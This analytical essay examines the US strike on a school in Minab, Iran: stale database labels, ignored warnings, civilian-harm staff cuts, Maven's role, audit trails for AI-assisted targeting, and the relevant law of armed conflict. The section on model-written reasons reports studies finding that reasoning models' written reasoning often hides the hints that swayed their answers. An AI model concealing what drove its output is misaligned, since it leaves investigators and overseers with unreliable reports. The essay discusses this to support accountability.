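An outdated entry does little harm if someone checks it before a strike. A former senior defence official told Lowell that a building in the database may not be reviewed again until someone considers attacking it. The check before the war was therefore the main chance to find out that a naval building had become a school.

US doctrine makes formal vetting optional at this point, according to The Decoder's summary. One former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed targets before the operation, but it is unclear whether it requested vetting. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a neglected career and said that as early as 2017 he could barely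 find people to fill posts.

Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’* relays a CNN report of 7 July that the military's own systems had warned senior officials that the intelligence on targets in Iran was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The targets went onto the strike list anyway. Two sources said that commanders had ignored the warnings out of "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists for the start of the war. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the warnings appeared inside the software that the Pentagon uses to develop targets.

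If these sources are right, reviewers could have caught the error without knowing about the 2019 note, by acting on the warning and looking at a recent picture. The reports don't include how many other targets carried the same warning, and that number affects how one judges the commanders. Ignoring a warning that appeared on five records out of 1,000 would be hard to excuse, but if it appeared on most of them, officers may have come to treat it as routine.

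Even then, the work might have been manageable. If half of 1,000 records carried a warning and each of those took two hours to re-vet, 20 people working 12-hour shifts would need a little over four days. In July, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to defence secretary Pete Hegseth that the administration had spent weeks planning the war, which makes haste a weaker excuse.

### Fewer staff and less time

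The Pentagon had also cut most of the staff whose job was to look for civilians. In late 2022 it set up the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence at the direction of Congress. According to Bryant, Hegseth later cut the office so deeply that it stopped updating the no-strike lists. He told the Associated Press that when he worked there, people already knew the lists were out of date.

Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that the department had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's own team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody from it looked at the Minab site before the strike. Bloomberg's investigation cites officials with direct knowledge of the internal inquiry. Two secondary accounts relay it: *Удар США по школе в Иране* (Калинин, 2026), a Russian-language news article, and *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That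 Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan American newsletter.

One former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of these cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. This is plausible but hard to prove. Ten people could not have studied thousands of targets closely in a few days, and the no-strike list was unreliable before the cuts. But a specialist in civilian harm would have had reason to search maps, websites and school listings that were not in the target file. Such a specialist reduces the share of errors that stay hidden, which the calculation above suggests is more useful than adding another reader of the same file.

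The officials who spoke to Bloomberg also said that, after a late-February order for an extensive assault, staff had much less time to finalize targets than in earlier wars. With Maven, work that had taken hours took minutes. Lowell reports that the list of possible targets for the opening phase ran into the thousands, and that it is unclear whether anyone verified each one. The late order is compatible with the weeks of planning the senators cited if the general plan was ready early and the scale of the first day was decided late.

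Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or contradictory intelligence on its own, but it did not do so for Minab. An official involved in the inquiry said they had been confident in their intelligence, and that Minab had shown the danger of being too confident.

This account is hard to reconcile with CNN's. If the target-development software displayed warnings about old data, it is odd that staff were waiting for an alert from Maven. The warnings may have appeared in a different program or gone only to senior officers. They may also have covered Iranian targets in general, with no specific warning from Maven about Minab. Or the two sets of sources may be protecting different people. Only the system's records or the official report could resolve the discrepancy.

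Circular reporting is also a risk with this evidence. The Los Angeles Times, the Associated Press, CNN and Bloomberg all relied on unnamed people close to the same inquiry, and the senators' letters repeat those reports without independently confirming them. Nearly every account mentions the 2019 note, but that detail could still come from a handful of officials. The satellite images, the missile fragments and the school's website are stronger evidence because anyone can examine them.

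### The strike and the death toll

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. on 28 February, a school day. When the news reached the school, teachers began calling parents to collect their children. State media announced school closures at 10:15, according to the Associated Press. A teacher who survived said that the first missile hit the school steps at about 11:16 and that a second hit the building less than a minute later.

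Bloomberg counts two missiles on the school and its immediate surroundings. Airwars (2026), a London-based group that documents civilian deaths in war, counts at least two, and Just Security describes three strikes. Other missiles hit the naval base. The Business Standard counted at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, which fits a planned attack on a whole compound better than a single stray missile.

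A verified video shows a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and ProPublica reports that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. The military's preliminary inquiry found that American forces hit the school by mistake while attacking the base.

Published death tolls range from 156 to 182.

| Source | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor, April, in Airwars | 156 | 120 pupils |
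| Airwars | 157 to 168 | At least 123 |
| Iranian state media, in Associated Press | 168 | No separate figure |
| Iranian state media, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | At least 175 | "Many" |
| U.S. Senate letter | At least 175 | About 120 |
| Iranian state media, in CNN's July report | 182 | 168 |

Airwars has the most careful count. It identified all 157 people in its minimum count by name, and every child on its list was 13 or younger. The prosecutor's total includes a fetus and replaced an earlier official figure of 168. CNN reported 168 children and 14 adults, probably because it took that earlier total to be the number of children. Iranian officials have used the deaths for propaganda, as Amnesty International pointed out, but their revised total is lower than the one most American politicians cite.

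### Whether AI was to blame

Many people blamed AI within days, partly because they had just read that the military used Claude in the Maduro raid. The title of *Incident 1492*, an entry in the AI Incident Database's public catalogue of harm involving AI, is more cautiously worded, describing a "purportedly" AI-enabled system that was "reportedly" implicated. Erfan's headline says that the Pentagon blames AI, but the article lists reliance on AI as one of three failures, alongside outdated intelligence and the cuts to staff. Anonymous officials described those failures to Bloomberg. The Pentagon itself said only that the investigation was continuing.

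Former officials told Albergotti in March that the people who gather intelligence and build target lists were at fault. He argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than an analyst and a simple internet search would have found the school. heise online blames an outdated database entry and a fast, software-supported process with too little human review.

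The dates support them on the origin of the error. The building was a school by about 2016, and an analyst had noticed this by 2019. Claude did not reach the Pentagon's classified networks until late 2024, so no language model in Maven could have created the wrong label.

A model could still have passed the label on. Lowell's source said that planners generate target lists from the database in Maven, sometimes with AI tools such as Claude, and sort them by measures such as distance or the probability of destruction. If a planner asked for naval facilities in the province, the software would have returned the school because the database listed it as a naval facility. A person reading the same database would have got the same result. No public evidence found so far shows that a language model chose the school, ranked it or summarised its file, but the Pentagon has released no record of what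 planners asked Claude, so this can't be ruled out.

The evidence about Maven as a whole is stronger, though it is second-hand. If staff expected the software to find stale records, they may have checked less carefully themselves. That would be an error of omission, the kind measured in the experiments on clinicians. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

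Palantir's reply is reasonable about the data, because the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the label. But it doesn't explain why officers expected a check that the company says was never its job. They might have picked up the idea from training, a demonstration or one another, but it isn't clear which from the published accounts.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for inconsistencies that people have missed. These functions suggest that such a check was technically possible and that somebody could have asked for it before the war. Erfan goes too far in treating them as close to an admission, because companies often improve a product after an accident they did not cause.

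Some targeting experts want more automation for this reason. The Decoder mentions a proposal to compare target lists automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Such a check would very likely have flagged the Minab target. But it would have helped only if commanders had acted on the warning, and CNN's sources describe commanders who already had warnings and went ahead. They might have done the same if an automatic check had produced 400 more warnings on the eve of a war.

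Maven may also have contributed by making a larger campaign possible. Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London told MyJoyOnline that the emphasis on speed and scale leaves very little time to verify targets. More targets mean more mistakes, even if the software adds none. In the hypothetical headquarters where half the errors stay hidden, 100 targets would lead to about one wrong strike and 1,000 to about ten. Albergotti, who defends the technology, also concedes that automation could produce deadly errors at scale.

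According to the public evidence, the error began in a human-maintained database, and the reviews that followed didn't catch it. The same evidence indicates that software made the pace possible and that some staff trusted it to do a check it didn't do.

### The unpublished investigation

Analysts finished the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week, and these pointed to the United States, Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In March the Pentagon opened a formal investigation. Michigan Public (2026) reported that it would include interviews with everyone from the planners to the crews who fired. An officer from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted his findings to the command in April.

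Central Command then held on to them. By early July, it had also not ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, according to three of Cohen's sources. In that stage, the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. The sources said leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when an assessment of this kind contradicted Trump's claims about the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites and the agency's director later lost his job. But another official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay came from the need to examine failures that went back years and involved many layers.

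Whichever explanation is right, the secrecy made similar mistakes harder to avoid. Cohen's sources said that Central Command restricted the interviews to a handful of officers, although commanders still ordering strikes on Iran could have learned from them. If other buildings in the database had changed use since their last review, the officers planning those strikes may not have known what to look for.

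The senators asked for the complete report by 20 July, along with an unclassified version and a plan to prevent a recurrence. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, also said that Congress had not received enough information. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

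Trump said in July that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was "possible", but he doubted that any report could be conclusive. He also suggested, without offering evidence, that images of the missile fragments might be AI-generated. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would not be published until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). A month after the elections, there was still no news of its release.

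## What an audit trail must record

An audit trail records the information, model output and human actions that led to a decision, and is protected from later alteration. An investigator who asks why a building was on a strike list depends on people's memories and whatever the software stored at the time. With a complete audit trail, an outsider could follow a target's file from the first source to the order to fire.

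The software and its users build up an audit trail during the work, before anyone knows whether a strike will be a mistake. Staff write an after-action report only when an operation is over, and they choose what to put in it. A performance test measures how often a system is right across many cases, so it can't show what happened in one of them. An explanation of why a model gave a certain answer can be wrong.

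Investigators can use the trail to reconstruct a decision and attribute each step to a person or a piece of software. Developers and commanders can use it to correct the system, even when nobody deserves blame. It can also reveal that people have started using a tool for something new. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) give the example of Maven, which began as a tool for analysing video before its operators found that they could use it for targeting. A legal review of the first use may not cover the second. Assaad and Dorsey want designers to build in auditability from the start, and armed forces to maintain it through target development, validation, the attack and the assessment afterwards.

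### The record for one target

In the earlier invented example, the militia left the warehouse beside the harbour in 2021. Suppose a clinic opened on the ground floor in 2023 and an air strike killed patients there in 2026. A usable record would have at least these ten fields.

| Field | Invented entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sources, with dates | Lease, 2019; list of depots, 2022, based on the lease; clinic's registration, 2023; war plan, 2024, based on the list | What did the force have on file, and how old was it? |
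| Documents retrieved | The lease, the list and the plan | What did the model have to work with? |
| Question asked | "Which militia depots near the harbour are active?" | Did the wording assume part of the answer? |
| Model and version | Name, build number, standing instructions, settings | Which software wrote the answer? |
| Full output | "Three documents indicate that the warehouse is probably an active depot." | What did the model contribute? |
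| Human edits | Analyst deletes "probably" at 09:14 | Who changed the meaning? |
| Warnings shown | "Last observation seven years old"; analyst closes it after two seconds | Did anyone have notice that the data was stale? |
| Who read what, and for how long | Analyst has the lease open for 40 seconds; lawyer and commander open only the edited summary | What evidence did each person see? |
| Objections | Lawyer asks whether civilians use the building; analyst replies "none known" | Did anyone raise a doubt, and who dealt with it? |
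| Approval | Commander approves at 10:31 "to stop resupply" | Who decided, when and why? |

The force had the clinic's registration on file, but the search didn't retrieve it. The model counted three documents as support, although all three were based on one lease. It still wrote "probably", but the analyst deleted the word. The lawyer asked the right question, but the answer relied on the same incomplete search. The commander never saw the warning.

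If the force had kept only the final summary, investigators would have read that the warehouse was an active depot and might have blamed the model for certainty that the analyst had added. With the whole record, they could tell the developers to include the clinic register in the search and to keep a warning attached to a summary until someone resolves it. They still couldn't say how much blame the analyst deserves, because an analyst who had an hour for the file would leave much the same edits as one who had 45 seconds.

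The audit trail needs a copy of each document as it stood at the time, because a link to a database entry is of little use if someone later updates the entry. The search results should include the documents that narrowly missed selection, so that reviewers can see what was left out. Reading times are better evidence that an officer didn't read a report than that they did. Nobody reads 30 pages in two seconds, but an officer can leave a report open for ten minutes without reading it.

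The trail should also record which component produced each result. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven recommended the Minab school site as a target. That could mean a database search returned the site, a ranking algorithm scored it highly, or a language model proposed it, and each would need a different fix.

Conversation is harder to record than clicks. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute describes NASA experiments in which flight crews with automated cues on their checklists talked less before deciding than crews with paper checklists. In a headquarters, a log might show the same two clicks whether the officers argued for five minutes or didn't speak at all, so someone has to write down any spoken objections.

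### Why investigators can't just rerun the model

With older software, an investigator can often reproduce a mistake by entering the same data again. This is harder with a language model, partly because randomness is deliberately built into how it chooses words. Even when operators switch that randomness off, the same input can produce different answers.

Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab explained in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) why a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. This usually doesn't affect the text, but when two words are almost equally likely to come next, it can change which one the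 model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

Horace He sent one question to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and got 80 different answers. After he rewrote the calculations so that the number of requests processed together no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten software took 42 seconds and the standard software took 26. A military that runs a model on its own servers could therefore get repeatable answers if it accepted the slower speed. It would also need to store the documents and instructions given to the model, since even a repeatable model's answer can change when its input changes.

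When a model can give different outputs for the same input, a rerun without an error is weak evidence that the original run was also free of it. Suppose a model makes a particular error in 5 per cent of runs. The chance that 20 reruns all miss the error is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Investigators would need 59 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The trail must therefore hold the full original output.

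Reruns are more useful for testing what the model would have written with different inputs. Investigators could give the model the warehouse documents 100 times with the clinic's registration and 100 times without it. If the clinic appeared in 90 of the summaries written with the registration and none of those written without it, they would have good evidence that the failed search affected the summary.

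Investigators can test a model only while it exists, and the Pentagon has already replaced Claude on Maven. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights, the numbers that define a trained model, of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That promise may not cover a version made only for classified networks, and preserving a model does not give investigators access to it. A force can keep its own copy of an open-weight model such as Nemotron. For other models, it would need a contract requiring the supplier to keep each version and the software around it available for inquiries.

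### Reasons written by the model

An investigator could also ask the model why it called the warehouse a depot, or read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The audit trail should record both as outputs, but neither is reliable evidence of what caused the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers could be fairly sure that the hint was the reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Length and detail are not evidence that the reasoning discloses what influenced the answer,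 since Claude's was longer on average when it left the hint out.

These were quiz questions, and both models are now old. The evaluation group METR also reported later in 2025 that when a hint was too complicated for a model to use without working through it in writing, the reasoning nearly always revealed that the model had used it. Written reasoning may therefore be a decent guide to a long calculation about fuel and range, but it is a much worse guide to whether a single label in a file swayed the answer. A model could classify a school as military because the database lists it as a naval facility, then explain the classification by the school's position near the base.

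Assaad and Dorsey argue that models whose reasoning nobody can interrogate are "ill-suited for military decision-making". Read strictly, that would rule out today's language models. Psychologists have known for decades that people also misreport their own reasons, but an investigator can question an officer and compare her account with those of colleagues who were in the room. Changing one document and seeing whether the answer changes is a better check than asking the model for its reasons. That check requires having kept the documents and the model.

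### What tamper-evident storage can prove

A force that has just hit a clinic has a motive to alter its records. Tamper-evident storage makes alterations detectable, though it doesn't prevent them. It usually relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters that serves as the file's fingerprint. Changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and in practice nobody can construct a different file with the same fingerprint.

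Each new entry in the log includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If rₙ is the nth record and H is the hash function, the nth fingerprint is

hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone restores the word "probably" in the warehouse file after the strike, that entry's fingerprint will no longer match the one stored in the next entry, which exposes the change. But an administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint and leave a consistent forgery. To prevent this, someone outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general, has to hold a copy of a recent fingerprint. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the log's contents, so the holder needs no access to the secrets.

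If the log still matches the fingerprint given to an outsider, it has not changed since then, but its entries may have been wrong from the start. An outdated label, for example, would still pass this check. The check also can't reveal a phone call that nobody logged, or edits an analyst made to a summary after pasting it into an email. If two people share a login, the log will attribute both people's actions to one of them.

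### The Pentagon's rules

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted a principle, reaffirmed the next year, that its AI must be "traceable". It defines this as giving "relevant personnel" an appropriate understanding of the technology, with "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". The principle mainly covers how engineers build and document a system, so a contractor could meet it with excellent design documents even if the headquarters using the product kept no record of what its analysts asked.

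According to the Department of War, the principles grew out of a proposal by the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the department. In its *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, the board asked only that "technical experts" understand the systems. The adopted text is broader and could include commanders and lawyers. The board also wanted people to remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems, but the adopted text omits that word and covers development, deployment and use.

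Policy since then has put more weight on speed. A strategy that Hegseth issued in January 2026 redefines "responsible AI". Defense One (2026) quotes its ban on models with ideological "tuning" and its demand that AI contracts permit "any lawful use", neither of which concerns record-keeping. The strategy also sets up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, as GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports. The board couldn't waive a logging rule that Congress had written into law, but it could presumably waive one that rested only on the 2020 principles, which are department policy.

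In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) said that commanders remain accountable for keeping the use of AI within the Constitution and the law, and ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (White House, 2026), lists clear lines of accountability among the aims. Naming the person accountable is a good start, but that person also needs records to explain what was done.

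### The Army's missing user logs

In an Army memo of 5 September 2025 about the prototype of Next Generation Command and Control, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising it, wrote, "We cannot see what users are doing." The system is a network that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, and it is separate from Maven. The defence company Anduril was building the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others.

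*Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, describes a memo on the system. The memo said that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and that the system didn't log their actions. Each fault makes the other worse when investigators try to establish who did what. If only six people can open a target file, investigators without a log can at least interview all six. In this system, anyone with an account might have read or misused the data.

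Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and the concerns had already been dealt with. Palantir said no vulnerabilities had been found in its platform, which doesn't answer the point about logs. The Army's chief information officer described the memo as part of the process for finding and fixing weaknesses, which is fair, since a prototype is the right place to find them. But according to Anduril, soldiers were firing live howitzer missions with the system that same month.

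Breaking Defense (2026) reported in June that the Army had since chosen Anduril, again with Palantir, to lead the system's common data layer in the programme's first major contract beyond the prototype. By August, officials described continuous scans of new software, along with risk assessments and technical reviews of every application (Axios, *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026). Those checks look for weaknesses in the code, so a program could pass all of them without keeping a record of who approved what.

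### Two strikes the military could not or would not trace

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find them. One strike that night, on a parked car in Iraq, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a condolence letter that didn't mention the circumstances.

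When reporters asked whether AI had played a part, a spokesperson for the US-led operation in Iraq and Syria first said that a comprehensive investigation had found "no indication" of it, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 that Moore had described. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) takes this as an admission that the military can't tell which strikes relied on AI. The statement is narrower than that, since it concerns one strike and one official's remarks, but it is still damaging. Matching a strike to a list of 85 targets takes only a target number and a tag for the software used, and even a basic audit trail would include both.

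The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. Investigators with no record of the software would find no indication of it, and they may not have looked. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm, says they examine whether civilians were hurt but have not explored the technology behind the choice of target. Better logs would achieve little unless someone checked them after a death.

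Tracking seems to have improved since. In 2025, the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. That would help investigators, provided the disclosure stays attached when someone copies the product into a target file. The sworn statement about Grok also links the model to a group of strikes, but not to any one target. General assurances reveal even less. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, but DefenseScoop noted that he didn't identify the AI systems in use.

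The public took much longer to learn of AI's role in the 2019 strike near Barisha that killed Barakat's two friends. Maven's computer vision reportedly detected their vehicle about 300 metres from a compound that US forces were raiding. The military opened its second review of the attack after an NPR investigation. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that outsiders did not know AI had been involved until Katrina Manson's book came out in 2026. For seven years, Barakat and the journalists who took up his case had no reason to ask about the software.

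An audit trail could show whether the screen labeled the object as a vehicle or as a threat, whether the ground commander knew that software had found it, whether anyone saw a weapon, and how many seconds passed between the detection and the order. It couldn't establish on its own who was in the vehicle. The account of Maven's role rests on Manson's reporting, and the military has released nothing that would confirm or refute it.

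Shabibi adds that the number of strikes Maven has aided since it reached Iraq and Syria in December 2017 remains classified. If the military has such a number, its answer about al-Rawi is hard to understand.

### Objections to keeping such records

Recording most of the ten fields need not slow down officers who have to hit a missile launcher before it moves, because the software can automatically save the question, the documents, the output, the warnings and the times. Staff have to type only the objections and the reason for approval. If that takes 30 seconds per target, 1,000 targets would take a little over eight hours of staff time, or 25 minutes each for a team of 20. That would be a real but small burden on the first day of a war. Units with poor connections could store their logs locally and upload them later, at the risk of losing some.

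The experiment on company emissions suggests that people object less when objecting takes more work, so one click should be enough to register a doubt, with the reason typed afterwards.

A harder objection is that a secret log satisfies nobody outside the military. Al-Rawi's family can't read one, and the military can withhold its findings as well as its data, as it has with its finished report on Minab. Much of a target file is properly secret because it would reveal informants and sensors. But cleared inspectors and members of Congress could check the logs, and having an outsider hold the fingerprints could make the logs harder to doctor in the meantime. The military could also publish whether AI contributed to a strike that killed civilians, and in what role, without exposing a source. None of this would oblige it to publish anything, so the objection holds for the families. That is a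 reason to add disclosure rules, which would be useless without the records.

I am most troubled by the objection that logs of individual clicks can shift blame to junior staff. The system records when an analyst deletes the word "probably", but it may not record that a general wanted 1,000 targets by morning or that an official cut the team that checked for civilians, so an investigator who starts with the log will find the analyst first.

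Logs could also make officers less willing to overrule a machine. The Modern War Institute article argues that a commander who follows his own judgment and is wrong may look reckless, while one who followed the AI can say he used the best tool available. A permanent record of every override would make commanders more afraid of looking reckless. Analysts may also stop writing down doubts if their superiors can search for them when deciding promotions.

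Logging more of what happens higher up the chain of command would remedy much of this. A target's record should include the orders that set the pace, the number of reviewers on shift, the number of files each had to clear and any instruction to ignore a class of warnings. The record would then show not only that the analyst spent two seconds on the warning, but also that she had 400 other files in her queue and which officer assigned them.

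## What the law asks of those who rely on the analysis

The law of armed conflict has no separate rule for advice from software. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reports that the law makes commanders responsible for their targeting decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the process they may use AI. A Pentagon official told him that responsibility for lawful use "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". An officer who relies on a model's summary therefore has the same duties as one who relies on a colleague's. It is difficult to work out how much checking those duties require.

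### The duties in the treaty

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the duties most fully. The table shows how the treaty's main targeting rules apply to the invented harbour warehouse. The militia left the building in 2021, and a clinic opened on its ground floor in 2023.

| Article | Duty | The warehouse in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 48, 51(2), 52(1) | Attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects | With the militia gone, the building is a civilian object, even if the database lists it as a depot |
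| 52(2) | Treat an object as military only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time | The 2019 lease is no evidence of use in 2026 |
| 50(1), 52(3) | In case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian, and presume that a normally civilian place, such as a school, is not in military use | An officer who knows of the clinic and merely suspects that fuel is stored upstairs must presume civilian use |
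| 51(4) | Launch no indiscriminate attack, such as one not directed at a specific military objective | Nobody may shell the whole harbour because a depot might be somewhere in it |
| 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | Launch no attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage | If the militia had stayed, the commander would have to weigh the patients' lives against the value of the depot |
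| 57(1), 57(2)(a)(i) | Take constant care to spare civilians and do everything feasible to verify that the target is military | Someone must look for evidence newer than the lease |
| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military | The crew must break off if they see patients at the door |

The duty to verify matters most for errors in analysis, because it requires somebody to test the file, while a wrong file can appear to satisfy the other rules. An analyst who reads "militia depot" has no doubt about the target, so the presumption that applies in cases of doubt does not apply. If nobody has recorded the clinic, the expected harm to civilians will be estimated at zero. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes the same problem at Minab, where an estimate of civilian harm could have looked proportionate while resting on false premises.

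The duty falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so it covers the staff as well as the commander. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military circumstances.

### Which rules bind the United States

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. It is still subject to customary international law, the rules that states follow because they accept them as binding. Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, writes that the United States doesn't dispute the customary status of the duty to take precautions. Just Security takes the same view of the definition of a military objective and of Article 57. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, considers the relevant rules binding on the United States, Israel and Iran, none of which is a party to the Protocol.

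The United States long resisted the presumption of civilian status, and the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, its legal guide for the armed forces, denied until a 2023 revision that customary law contained one. Section 5.4.3.2 now requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. A database label counts as information, so an outdated label could defeat the presumption if relying on it was reasonable.

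The Manual also describes the duty to take precautions in more forgiving terms than the treaty. In a passage quoted in Lawfire's *Yes, the Minab school case investigation is “complex”* (2026), it describes the duty as one of "due regard or diligence, not an absolute requirement to do everything possible". Another passage accepts that war often justifies acting on information that would be too limited in peacetime. The two texts differ less than they appear to, since the treaty's "everything feasible" never meant everything imaginable. But under the Manual's wording, an officer who has been diligent can stop checking without having to explain why the next check was impracticable, as the treaty's wording would require.

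### The reasonable commander

Lawyers trace the rule against judging commanders by hindsight to the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whom a US military tribunal tried at Nuremberg. As his army retreated through northern Norway in 1944, he ordered it to destroy housing and other property across the Finnmark region to keep Soviet troops from using them. The pursuit he feared did not come. In 1948 the tribunal accepted that the destruction might well have been unnecessary in retrospect, but it acquitted him on that charge because of how the situation had looked to him at the time. It convicted him of other crimes.

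The tribunal excused a commander's mistaken conclusion reached after considering the relevant factors and possibilities, so the ruling gives little help to a commander who considered nothing. The tribunal was also deciding one man's criminal guilt for destroying property, so the acquittal doesn't settle what a state must do to verify a target.

Later law made the standard more objective. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. A commander who acts honestly but carelessly can fail that standard.

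Much of the disagreement over Minab is about the meaning of "available". The word can cover only what the commander had in front of him, which was a file that described a naval building. It can cover everything his forces knew, including the note that an analyst made in 2019. Or it can also cover what a feasible check would have told him, which here means whatever a new satellite picture would have shown.

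Boothby, a former deputy head of the Royal Air Force's legal services, insists that planners be judged on the information they had at the time. He adds that attackers are responsible for obtaining as much relevant information as possible beforehand. The two statements are consistent if an investigator first asks whether the planners looked hard enough, then whether their belief was reasonable given what they found. If only the second question counted, a commander could improve his legal position by not looking for information.

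### When relying on a model is reasonable

The argument that a commander may lawfully rely on a model's analysis has five premises:

1. The law requires feasible verification and reasonable judgment, not certainty.
2. No commander can examine all the evidence personally, so the law must allow reliance on analysis done by others.
3. Such reliance is reasonable if the commander has good grounds to believe the source is reliable on that type of question.
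4. A language model can be as reliable as a human analyst on some types of question, and tests can establish which.
5. If tests have established this, and neither the information at hand nor any feasible check would have exposed an error, the commander has met the duty to verify.

It follows that relying on a model can be lawful even when the model is wrong and civilians die.

Few lawyers would dispute the first two premises, but the fourth is more contested. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) argues that systems that produce statistical probabilities lack the understanding of context needed to judge doubt or take constant care. This is a strong objection to letting a model decide whether an attack is lawful, but a weaker one when the model only supplies facts, such as which units have used a building since June, and a person makes the legal judgment.

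Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that the Minab investigation would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and, by extension, on the output of any AI system involved. Corn applies the same test to both, which supports the third premise.

If nobody has measured how often the model is wrong about buildings like the warehouse, the commander has no good grounds for trusting it, because 1,000 targets would include 10 wrong entries at an error rate of 1 per cent and 100 at 10 per cent. Commanders seldom know the error rate of their analysts either, but they can ask an analyst what she looked at, and her superiors have seen her earlier work. Using an untested model isn't unlawful in itself, but its output is a lead that somebody has to verify by other means before an attack.

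If the screen warns that a building was last observed seven years ago, the commander no longer has a reason to trust its label, although the warning doesn't show that civilians use the building. The commander can order a check or postpone the attack. Attacking without a check is defensible only if a check is impracticable and the attack can't wait. This holds even if half the records carry the same warning, because the data behind each one is still old.

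The fifth premise fails if a recent satellite picture was on file, would have taken ten minutes to examine, and would have revealed the error. A picture might not have revealed the error about the warehouse, because a clinic on the ground floor can look like any other part of the building from above. The useful check there would be a map or a register of health facilities. Planners have to choose checks that could expose the mistakes they are likely to make.

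Lawfire argues that not every target can be scrutinised before an attack as closely as Minab was afterwards. This is a fair description of 28 February, but the attacker chose when to start the war and how many targets to hit on the first day. Haste is a good excuse for a crew under fire, but a weaker one for an attacker who had those choices.

The best defence of the pace is that it preserves surprise. Missile launchers and commanders disperse once bombs start falling, and such military considerations affect which precautions count as feasible. This justifies speed against targets that can move, but it doesn't obviously justify attacking a fixed building on the first morning when its file is out of date, since planners could have delayed that strike for a day or two while someone checked.

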